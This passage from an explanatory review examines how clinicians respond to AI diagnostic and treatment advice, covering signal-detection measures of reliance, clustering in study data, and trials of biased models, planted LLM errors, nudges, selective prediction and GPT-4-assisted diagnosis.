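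Both rates depend partly on how willing the clinicians are to take advice of any kind. To separate that willingness from the ability to tell good advice from bad, researchers can borrow a measure called d′ ("d-prime") from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Let H be the share of right advice that clinicians followed (0.80) and F the share of wrong advice that they followed (0.40). Then

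d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Here z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is about 1.1. A d′ of zero means that clinicians follow right and wrong advice equally often. The calculation assumes that the advice's apparent credibility varies along a normal curve, with the same spread for right and wrong advice.

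A second measure, the response bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], captures the general tendency to accept or reject advice. In the example it is −0.29, and a negative value means a tendency to accept. A more trusting group that follows 95% of the right advice and 71% of the wrong advice also has a d′ of about 1.1, but its c is −1.1. Its over-reliance is much worse, yet it would make about 82 right decisions out of 100 because most of the advice is right. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the accepted errors do.

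With few cases per clinician, d′ becomes crude. If a clinician follows all the right advice or none of the wrong advice, z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. With this correction, a clinician who follows all three pieces of right advice and none of the three pieces of wrong advice has rates of 0.875 and 0.125, and a d′ of 2.3. Following one piece of wrong advice would lower d′ to about 1.5.

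### Agreement is not influence

In the invented example, the clinicians' final decisions matched the AI's advice 72 times out of 100. This says little about the AI's influence, because the clinicians might have chosen the same option anyway. Suppose that they had recorded their first answers:

| First answer | Advice | Decisions | Final answer matched advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
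| Wrong | Right | 24 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 5 |

The clinicians already agreed with the AI in 61 cases before they saw any advice. They changed their minds in 11.

In the veterinary study, radiologists' final answers matched the model's on 91% of findings when they saw its output at once and on 89% when they answered first. These figures don't show heavy reliance on the model, because it flagged only 11% of the findings as present. A radiologist who left every answer at the default "no", without looking at the X-ray or the model's output, would also have matched the model 89% of the time.

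Fogliato and colleagues found a way to detect influence without asking for a first answer. The interface showed a red triangle beside any finding that the model scored at 0.60 or above. Findings just above and just below this threshold should be about equally likely to be real, so a sudden jump in how often radiologists marked them suggests that the triangle itself swayed the radiologists. Those who saw the model's output at once marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Among those who answered before seeing the output, the figures were 25% and 40%.

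Once researchers have the clinicians' first answers, they can analyze only the cases in which the clinician and the AI disagreed. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected after receiving correct advice, here 8 / 24 = 33%. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that people kept despite wrong advice, here 12 / 15 = 80%.

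These invented figures are close to real ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions. Four datasets covered skin cancer or colonoscopy, and the rest covered non-medical tasks such as spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its correct advice 34% of the time and resisted its wrong advice 80% of the time. Under-reliance was the more common error, though most participants were not clinicians.

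Limiting the analysis to cases where clinicians initially disagreed with the advice can reverse their apparent tendency to accept or reject it. In the invented example, d′ falls from 1.1 to 0.4 because clinicians no longer get credit for answers they already knew. The response bias changes from −0.29 to +0.64, so clinicians who seemed inclined to accept advice now seem inclined to reject it.

Definitions of over-reliance differ in the same way. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when a person abandons a correct first answer to follow wrong advice, which gives 3 / 15 = 20% in the example instead of 40%. Raees and Papangelis found that about half of their 22 studies judged reliance by final answers alone and about half used the ratios from Schemmer and colleagues. The same behaviour could therefore produce an over-reliance rate twice as high in one study as in another.

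Neither definition handles the five cases in the bottom row well. The clinicians were already wrong before the advice, and the advice did not change their answers. But it may have stopped them from checking further and finding the mistake.

### Many decisions from few clinicians

One of the colonoscopy datasets that Berger and colleagues used contains 5,040 decisions, but only ten experts made them, each judging 504 cases. If two of the ten were very trusting of advice, over 1,000 decisions would reflect that trust, and collecting more decisions from the same ten people would not show whether trusting experts are common.

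Statisticians call this clustering. In the extreme case, where each clinician either always follows the AI or never does, 5,040 decisions contain only ten pieces of information about how often experts follow advice. For cases in between, a standard approximation divides the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per clinician and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same clinician. Even if ρ is only 0.05, the divisor is about 26, and the 5,040 decisions carry as much information as roughly 190 independent ones. This is less of a problem in crossover studies, because comparing each clinician with and without advice cancels out that clinician's general leaning. But clinicians also differ in how strongly advice affects them, and the comparison does not cancel out those differences.

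Decisions cluster by case too. If one planted error is obvious, nearly everyone will catch it, and doubling the number of clinicians will only give a more precise estimate of how obvious that error is. Researchers need more cases to generalise to other errors.

Fogliato and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgements in their veterinary study, but they estimated its statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at about 60% for a difference of one percentage point in agreement with the model. They calculated uncertainty by resampling whole radiologists instead of single judgements. This correctly accounts for clustering by clinician, but it doesn't show how the results might change with a different set of X-rays.

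Festor and colleagues compared proportions across 228 trials from 38 physicians, using simple tests that treat every trial as independent. Their main result was that physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. That gap would be more than five standard errors wide even if each physician counted as a single observation, so clustering by physician does not explain it. Clustering by case remains a concern because the study had only six patient scenarios.

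### Dose changes among 86 intensive care doctors

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured the influence of advice without asking doctors for an answer before they saw it. On a computer, 86 intensive care doctors viewed records of real patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. The 24 patients came from a Boston hospital database. The researchers hand-picked half to cover cases where the AI agreed and disagreed with past treatment, and the other half represented typical groups of patients in the database.

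Each doctor worked through 16 cases, the first four of them as practice. In the remaining 12, the doctor saw the patient's data in one of four conditions: alone; with a chart of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients; with the dose recommended by the AI Clinician, the group's sepsis model; or with that dose and a list of the five patient features that most influenced the model's classification of the patient. Each doctor worked in all four conditions (a crossover design), and separate groups of doctors saw the same patient in different conditions. The team could therefore compare doses for the same patient with and without advice.

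| Added information | Average shift in fluid (ml/hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms/kg/minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI dose | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The AI's recommendation changed doses, and adding an explanation made no clear difference. The researchers did not adjust for multiple comparisons, but three of the four AI results would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the six tests in the table.

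The sizes of the shifts need more careful interpretation. The team ignored the direction of each change, so a group that gave 50 ml more and a group that gave 50 ml less both counted as a shift of 50 ml. The figures therefore don't show that doctors moved towards the AI's dose. Two groups of doctors who got no advice would also differ by some amount on this measure, so part of each figure is probably ordinary variation.

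The researchers separately examined how close doctors' doses were to the AI's. They report no link with doctors' attitudes to AI or years of experience. For vasopressor, the link with experience had a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold, but the correlation was tiny (−0.086), so experience explained almost none of the variation. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not choose doses closer to the AI's either, which is a good reason to measure decisions instead of relying on questionnaires about a tool's usefulness.

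The study did not record the doses doctors would have chosen before they saw the advice, so it cannot give a weight of advice for any single decision. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they could only infer how the advice affected doctors' reasoning, and suggest studies in which doctors think aloud.

### Responses between acceptance and rejection

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) ran a think-aloud study with 24 intensive care clinicians from an academic hospital system in the eastern United States: 15 senior physicians, six advanced practice providers and three physicians in specialist training. In video sessions of 20 to 50 minutes, each clinician voiced their thoughts while deciding on fluids and vasopressors for four patients, then gave a short interview.

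The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician that the researchers had trained on newer data. They picked patients for whom its recommendation differed from usual practice. Every clinician treated the first patient without AI, then saw a plain text recommendation, then one with an explanation, and then one with a chart of alternative treatments. For each drug, the clinicians chose whether to start or increase it, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

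Clinicians' choices matched the AI's on both drugs in about 42% of decisions when they saw its recommendation and in 33% when they did not. Reporting only the first figure would omit how often clinicians made the same choices as the AI without seeing its advice. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, and practice could also have contributed to it because the condition without AI always came first.

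The advice may have changed clinicians' decisions without bringing them into agreement with the AI. Clinicians' choices matched the treatment that most senior physicians in the study had chosen unaided 63% of the time without AI and 50% with it. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from that treatment, only six matched the AI on both drugs. This pattern was not statistically significant either, but the recordings suggest an explanation for it.

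Two researchers coded the transcripts, and the team sorted the clinicians into four groups. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout. Three considered each recommendation and then accepted or rejected it whole, and two trusted at least part of every recommendation. The largest group, with 12 clinicians, did what the team calls negotiating. They took some parts of a recommendation and changed or postponed others. One followed the advice to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added some. Another accepted the vasopressor in principle but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Even in this group, the advice had no influence on half of the decisions.

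A table of followed and rejected advice would misclassify many of these responses. The doctor who postponed the vasopressor would count as rejecting the advice, although it might shape the patient's treatment two hours later. Weight of advice handles a partial change in one dose, but it ignores timing, and a recommendation for two drugs needs two weights. Some of the clinicians who ignored the AI said it had made them more or less sure of their decision, which neither measure detects. Festor and colleagues recorded confidence and requests for senior help before and after the advice, and used eye-tracking, which can pick up some of these responses.

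The four groups would probably differ in size elsewhere. Each clinician made only three decisions with AI, on patients chosen to provoke disagreement. Negotiation may also be more common for treatments with two adjustable doses than for a diagnosis. Thinking aloud could have encouraged negotiation too, since people who have to explain a decision may examine the advice more closely than they would on a busy ward.

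## What happens when the advice is wrong

In the main vignette experiments that planted errors in the AI's advice, clinicians made clearly worse decisions when the advice was wrong than when it was right. Researchers still dispute why. Clinicians may defer to the advice because it comes from a machine, or they may be reasoning from bad information, as they would if a colleague had given them the same wrong advice.

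### A biased model and 457 hospital clinicians

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran one of the largest of these experiments, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023 as *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took an online survey about patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and severe difficulty in breathing. For each patient, they read the symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results and looked at a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways) was a cause. Because a patient can have more than one of these conditions, they gave a separate answer for each.

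Each clinician was due to see nine vignettes. The first two came without AI, to establish a baseline. The next six included a model's score for each of the three conditions, and the model was biased in three of those six vignettes. The last came with a consultation from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist, a newspaper for hospital doctors. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see an explanation with the scores.

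Without AI, clinicians gave the right answer 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Scores alone | Scores with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model's harm was about four times as large as the standard model's benefit. Suppose a hospital's model helps doctors by 2.9 points with most patients but hurts them by 11.3 points with one group. By a rough calculation, the overall gain disappears once that group makes up a fifth of patients (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 20%).

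The researchers built the bias as a simple rule, according to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*. Each clinician saw only one of three versions. The first gave a high pneumonia score to every patient aged 80 or over. The second gave a high heart failure score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity. The third gave a high COPD score whenever the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter. In each version, the standard model produced the scores for the other two conditions.

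These rules imitate a common failure, in which a model learns a shortcut from its training data. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives an example in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. If doctors have under-diagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could learn to link being female with lower risk.

All three rules erred towards finding disease, so most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients didn't have. The experiment didn't test a model that systematically missed disease, which might mislead clinicians more or less than this one did. Only one of the three scores was biased in any vignette, so if the average loss of 11 points covers all three answers, the loss on the biased condition itself was larger.

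### Why the heat maps did not help much

The explanations were heat maps, coloured overlays marking the areas of the X-ray that had most influenced the score. For the standard model, they could highlight the diseased part of the lung. The pneumonia version of the biased model had actually been trained to predict age, and its heat maps highlighted the bones, whose density changes with age. A clinician who saw that a pneumonia score was based on the collarbones should have discarded it.

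Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant these flaws to be obvious and was surprised when they made so little difference. Explanations recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The interval excludes a full recovery, but it includes a recovery of 7 points, which would be useful because it is more than half the loss.

Jabbour says a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. That takes some knowledge of how models fail, and AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. A heat map also shows where a model found its evidence but not what that evidence was, so someone who doesn't know that bones reveal age may take coloured bones for a quirk of the display. Written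 reasoning that a doctor can check against the case might work better.

Many clinicians may also have barely looked at the maps. An online survey can't show whether they did, but eye-tracking in a simulation suite can. The researchers add that their participants were younger than average and treated patients, and that other specialists might read the explanations better. Radiologists are an obvious group to test. Still, the finding is awkward for regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, but the clinicians in this study mostly made the same mistakes when shown the explanations.

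### Optional advice from ChatGPT

The clinicians in the Michigan survey were shown the scores, and most had little reason to know how such a model could fail. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026), Qazi and colleagues tested doctors who had more protection against wrong advice. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, which covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors were also free to ignore the AI.

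*Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a trial of 44 doctors that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary diagnostic resources and, if they wanted, recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For 22 doctors, the recommendations were unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The registration describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. The cases came in random order so that doctors couldn't spot a pattern.

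Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next diagnostic steps. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and doctors with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors with flawed advice named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

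These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation hurt the performance of a doctor who read it. They seem to cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If so, and if the two groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the three flawed cases was about twice the average loss. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, also reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, and the inserted errors could not have misled the rest.

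GPT-4o is now an old model. This matters less than it would in a test of the model's accuracy, because the researchers wrote the errors. But a newer model would make fewer mistakes, and doctors used to it being right might check it less.

The doctors in the trial still missed a lot of errors after 20 hours of instruction, which included practice in critical evaluation. This does not show that the training failed, because the trial had no untrained group and the doctors might have done even worse without the course.

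### Bad information or deference to a machine

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling this result "automation bias". The lower scores may reflect the ordinary effect of bad information rather than deference to a machine. A doctor who read the same errors in a textbook or heard them from a consultant might have done just as badly.

The objection is limited but sound, because the trial compared wrong AI advice only with correct AI advice. That comparison combines as many as three effects. Doctors given wrong advice lost the help that correct advice would have given them. The wrong advice may also have misled them into doing worse than they would have done alone, and it may have misled them more than usual because it came from a machine.

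The largest effect of wrong advice can be the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. In the Macquarie chest X-ray study, this loss accounted for about two-thirds of the difference in accuracy between cases with correct advice and cases with wrong advice.

Two extra control groups would separate the effects. One gets no advice, and the other gets the same wrong advice from a human. Suppose a trial with both produced these invented scores:

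| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Correct advice from an AI | 85 |
| No advice | 75 |
| Wrong advice from a colleague | 72 |
| The same wrong advice from an AI | 70 |

Doctors scored 85 with correct AI advice, 75 with no advice and 70 with wrong AI advice. Of the 15-point gap between correct and wrong AI advice, ten points are therefore lost help and five are harm from being misled. Doctors given the same wrong advice by a colleague scored 72, so three of those five points are the effect of wrong advice from any source, and only two are due to its coming from an AI. For this comparison to be fair, doctors would need to be told that the colleague and the AI had the same record of accuracy. Otherwise, the trial would be comparing their reputations.

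The trial that Qazi and colleagues registered in the AEA RCT Registry as *Trust or Verify?* had two groups and neither of these controls. An earlier trial had the first, a group without AI advice. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a January 2021 comparison between 11 physicians who read 16 cases with an AI's ten suggested diagnoses and 11 who read the same cases without them. The AI's list left out the true diagnosis in exactly half the cases, so doctors who saw an unhelpful list can be compared with doctors who saw none. However, 11 doctors per group is a very small sample.

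It also helps to count how often doctors give the same wrong answer the AI suggested, because a doctor working alone may miss a diagnosis in many ways and will seldom make the tool's exact mistake by chance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) set out to measure this with physicians who interviewed a simulated patient by voice, with or without live AI help. The researchers looked for submitted diagnoses that matched an incorrect suggestion on the screen.

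The Michigan group has stronger evidence that wrong advice can leave clinicians less accurate than no advice. In the JAMA experiment, the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points compared with working without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) then repeated the comparison in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, using a model's own mistakes instead of planted errors. They gave 259 clinicians in nine US states cases drawn from 45 real patients with respiratory failure. Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. On conditions for which the model's predictions were almost all wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the predictions, a loss of 12 points.

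Neither experiment shows whether the same wrong advice from a human would have done as much damage. The answer affects which remedy a hospital should choose. If doctors defer to machines in particular, warnings about AI might help. If they are equally open to any confident suggestion, the hospital needs better checks on advice in general, or a rule that doctors form their own view first.

### The same advice under two names

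In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared how 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency medicine physicians responded to advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human. The physicians in the second group often read chest X-rays but have less training in doing so than radiologists. Each participant saw eight cases with an X-ray, a short history, and findings with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. The cases with wrong advice varied at random.

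One of the two things the experiment varied was the stated source of the advice. Some participants were told that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both were described as having a record "on par with experts in the field". Each participant saw only one label, so that nobody would compare the two.

Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other physicians were about 38 points less accurate. Whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much. Anyone relying only on a questionnaire about trust would therefore have wrongly concluded that the AI's mistakes would not affect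 radiologists.

This is the best evidence here for the reply by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but it has limits. The p-values for the label's effect were 0.18 for radiologists and 0.08 for the others, and the margins of error are wide enough that one label could have changed the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about two. The study could therefore have missed a modest effect of labeling advice as a machine's. It also had no group without advice, so it can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of help from correct advice, which accounts for part of each 40-point gap.

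Gaube and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis and, if not, to give another. When the advice was wrong, they counted any disagreement as a correct answer, even if the alternative was also wrong. The figures therefore measure how well physicians told good advice from bad, and they overstate how often those who rejected bad advice made the right diagnosis. Asking physicians whether they agree may also produce more agreement than asking them to enter a diagnosis in a blank box.

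The study is also five years old. In 2021 few of these physicians would have had access to a fluent chatbot, and "CHEST-AI" may have sounded like a research prototype. The same experiment could come out differently if the advice were attributed to a language model. But the general pattern predates both kinds of AI. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review about diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, describes an experiment in which physicians were better at accepting correct diagnostic suggestions than at rejecting incorrect ones.

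### Trying to make doctors more careful

In June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted a preprint on a possible remedy, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without restricting it. The 72 doctors in this trial, all with AI training, worked through six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, and this time both groups received them.

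The nudge had two parts. First, doctors saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, so that they would not expect perfection. Then each recommendation came with its own accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, both based on the average of three language models from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the interval is wide and the true benefit could be slight. The trial's main question, according to its registration (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*), was whether the nudge reduces uncritical acceptance of incorrect recommendations. The score averages cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not show whether the nudge did this or whether it also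 put doctors off good advice.

The missing breakdown between sound and flawed cases could reverse the conclusion. A rise of 7.6 points across three sound and three flawed cases might reflect a 15.2-point gain on the flawed cases and no change on the sound ones, or just as easily a 20-point gain on the flawed cases and a 4.8-point drop on the sound ones. If the tool were wrong in 5% of cases instead of half, the first pattern would still raise the average by about 0.8 points. The second would lower it by about 3.6 points, because the nudge would make doctors worse in nearly all cases. Qazi and colleagues plan to release the participants' data when the article is published, and anyone could then repeat this calculation with real figures.

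The traffic light is itself advice from a machine, although the preprint presents it as a nudge that preserves clinical judgement. A doctor who rejects a recommendation because the light is red may be deferring to three models instead of one, which may be sensible if the light is usually right. It was probably easier for the light to be right here than it would be in practice, because the researchers had inserted the errors. Other models can catch an error that somebody typed in, but they might all make the same real mistake as ChatGPT. A trial with a traffic light that was sometimes wrong would show whether doctors were thinking harder or just following the colour.

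A more drastic approach is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong, which computer scientists call selective prediction. Jabbour and colleagues tested it in their 2025 experiment with 259 clinicians, 125 of whom saw all the model's predictions. For the other 134, the software hid every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect filter, and showed a message that the model "defers to you". The researchers knew which predictions were wrong because they had the true diagnoses, but a hospital would have to guess.

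Even with this nearly ideal filter, hiding the wrong predictions only partly removed the damage to accuracy. It also changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. Those who saw the message left significantly more patients without a needed treatment than clinicians did without AI. In respiratory failure, that may be worse than treating unnecessarily. Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a hint that nothing was wrong, even though each had ticked a box beforehand confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

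In this experiment, doctors who got no advice on a case behaved differently from doctors who had no tool. Developers have often assumed that the two behave alike when testing selective prediction without clinicians, using stored human answers for the cases where the tool withholds its advice.

### Who is most easily misled

Experience offers some protection when the error is one that an expert can see. *Augmentation or erosion?* breaks down the 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues by the radiologists' experience, giving the share of mammograms they put in the right category:

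| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but still less than half the time. The groups were small, and every mammogram was read with a suggestion, so some of the difference may exist because beginners needed the help more. Even so, the result would be just as worrying for a department that gives the tool to its trainees.

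Gaube and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiment. Among physicians with less training in reading X-rays, 42% accepted both wrong suggestions they received and 17% rejected both. Among radiologists, 28% accepted both and 28% rejected both. These shares imply that radiologists were right on about 50% of cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians on about 38%.

In other settings experience has made little difference. In the sepsis study by Nagendran and colleagues, for example, it was almost unrelated to how close doctors came to the AI's dose. This is probably because doctors can't learn the correct dose through long practice when specialists disagree about what it is, whereas a radiologist with 20 years of practice can see that a suggested tumour isn't there.

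Gaube and colleagues conclude that susceptibility varies widely between individuals. Their figures are weak evidence for this, because each person saw only two wrong suggestions. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each one, 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both by luck alone, close to the 28% observed for each. The same calculation for the other physicians predicts 39% and 14%, and the observed figures were 42% and 17%. Unsurprisingly, none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, such as attitudes to AI, significantly predicted who would accept wrong suggestions. To find out whether some doctors are consistently more susceptible, researchers would need to show each of them many more wrong suggestions.

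Familiarity with AI may matter too. In the 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the rise in untreated patients after the "defers to you" message was greatest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice. Clinicians chose for themselves whether to use AI, so another difference between the groups could explain this result. If familiarity does matter, the rise should shrink as more clinicians use these tools, and results from 2021 or 2022 may already be out of date on this point.

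Low confidence and time pressure are also often suspected of leading clinicians to follow wrong advice, but the evidence on them is older and more mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites Lee and Moray's 1992 finding that people lean on automation when they trust it more than themselves, and a 2012 finding by Gino and colleagues that less confident people seek more advice. Neither result is specific to doctors. In the X-ray experiment, physicians were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, so many seem to have had doubts that they didn't act on. In an editorial accompanying the JAMA experiment, Rohan Khera and others expected time pressure to make matters worse, according to AuntMinnie. *Stuck on Suggestions* finds the research on time pressure divided, with an effect that may depend on the task.

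The errors chosen for a test probably matter as much as the doctors chosen. In the X-ray experiment, physicians did well on one case whichever advice they got, and poorly on another even with correct advice. Wrong advice did the most harm in two cases where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the very top of the lungs. Physicians often miss abnormalities in these places unaided, so advice that there was nothing there was easy to believe.

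## Whether ordinary AI advice improves decisions on written cases

To find out whether an AI tool helps overall, researchers have to give clinicians the advice a model actually produces, right or wrong. Trials with planted errors show what clinicians do with wrong advice, but they can't measure the overall benefit because the researchers set the error rate. In most trials that used a model's actual advice, language models raised doctors' scores on written cases. The gains ranged from almost nothing to about 27 percentage points, and on diagnosis, doctors using a model usually still scored below the model alone.

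### GPT-4 and 50 physicians

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that later researchers most often compare their own with. In late 2023, 50 US physicians, about half still in training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their ordinary resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and a random half could also use ChatGPT Plus, running GPT-4.

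The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 should not have been trained on them. For each case, the physician listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then named the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored every part of the answer without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians could therefore earn points for sound reasoning as well as for the right diagnosis.

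Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and physicians without it 74%. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The researchers also gave each case to GPT-4 alone three times, and its answers had a median score of 92%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30. The interval is wide partly because GPT-4 produced only 18 answers.

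### Why access alone brought little

The 22 surviving transcripts show that every physician used the chatbot; three other transcripts were lost. Goh and colleagues suggest that the problem was how physicians used it. For the model-only test, the team had refined a prompt over several attempts and entered it with the full case. The physicians got no such prompt, and 14 of the 50 had used a language model at most once. A doctor who asks a narrow question about one symptom will get a narrower answer than one who pastes in the whole case.

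Physicians may also have settled on a diagnosis early and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The saved transcripts could help test them, since they show what each physician asked and whether the right diagnosis appeared on the screen.

The scoring may also explain part of the gap. A chatbot tends to fill in every box on a form, while a doctor with an hour for six cases may leave out evidence that seems obvious. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes the physicians' lower scores as reflecting a less comprehensive set of reasoning steps. Leaving out a step matters less to a patient than a missed diagnosis. On the final diagnosis alone, the odds of an answer that was at least partly correct were nearly twice as high with access to GPT-4 (odds ratio 1.9), but the confidence interval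 ran from 0.9 to 4.0, so the difference could be due to chance.

The team designed the trial to detect an 8-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a similar trial in which 92 physicians worked through five patient-management cases, again using ordinary resources either alone or with GPT-4. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The review suggests that the task, the scoring or how physicians used the tool could explain the better result. It could also be due to chance, because the two trials' intervals overlap a good deal.

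### Trained doctors in Pakistan

Before their trials with planted errors, Qazi and colleagues tested ordinary advice from GPT-4o. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that trial, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Sixty physicians trained to use language models had 75 minutes to work through up to six cases, either with their usual resources alone or with GPT-4o as well. Among the 58 who finished, the average score was 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (22.8 to 32.2), and the two groups took about the same time.

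The trial doesn't test the researchers' conclusion that AI education is critical, because every doctor took the 20-hour course before the random assignment. The 27.5-point difference therefore measures what GPT-4o adds for trained doctors. To measure what training adds, researchers would also have to give GPT-4o to untrained doctors.

A more obvious difference from the American trial is how physicians scored without AI, which was 43% in Pakistan and 74% in the United States. A doctor who starts at 74% could not gain 27 points even with perfect answers.

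GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. LUMS, the university where the trial's leaders work, reports that doctors still beat the model in 31% of cases, and Qazi says those cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. Some of those wins are probably luck, because scores vary from one answer to the next and the weaker side will sometimes score higher.

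### A chatbot that compares its answers with the doctor's

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the six cases and scoring scheme from Goh and colleagues but changed how doctors worked with the model. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions without retraining it. The doctor and the model each analysed the case, and the software then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. The doctor could discuss any of this with the chatbot before giving a final answer.

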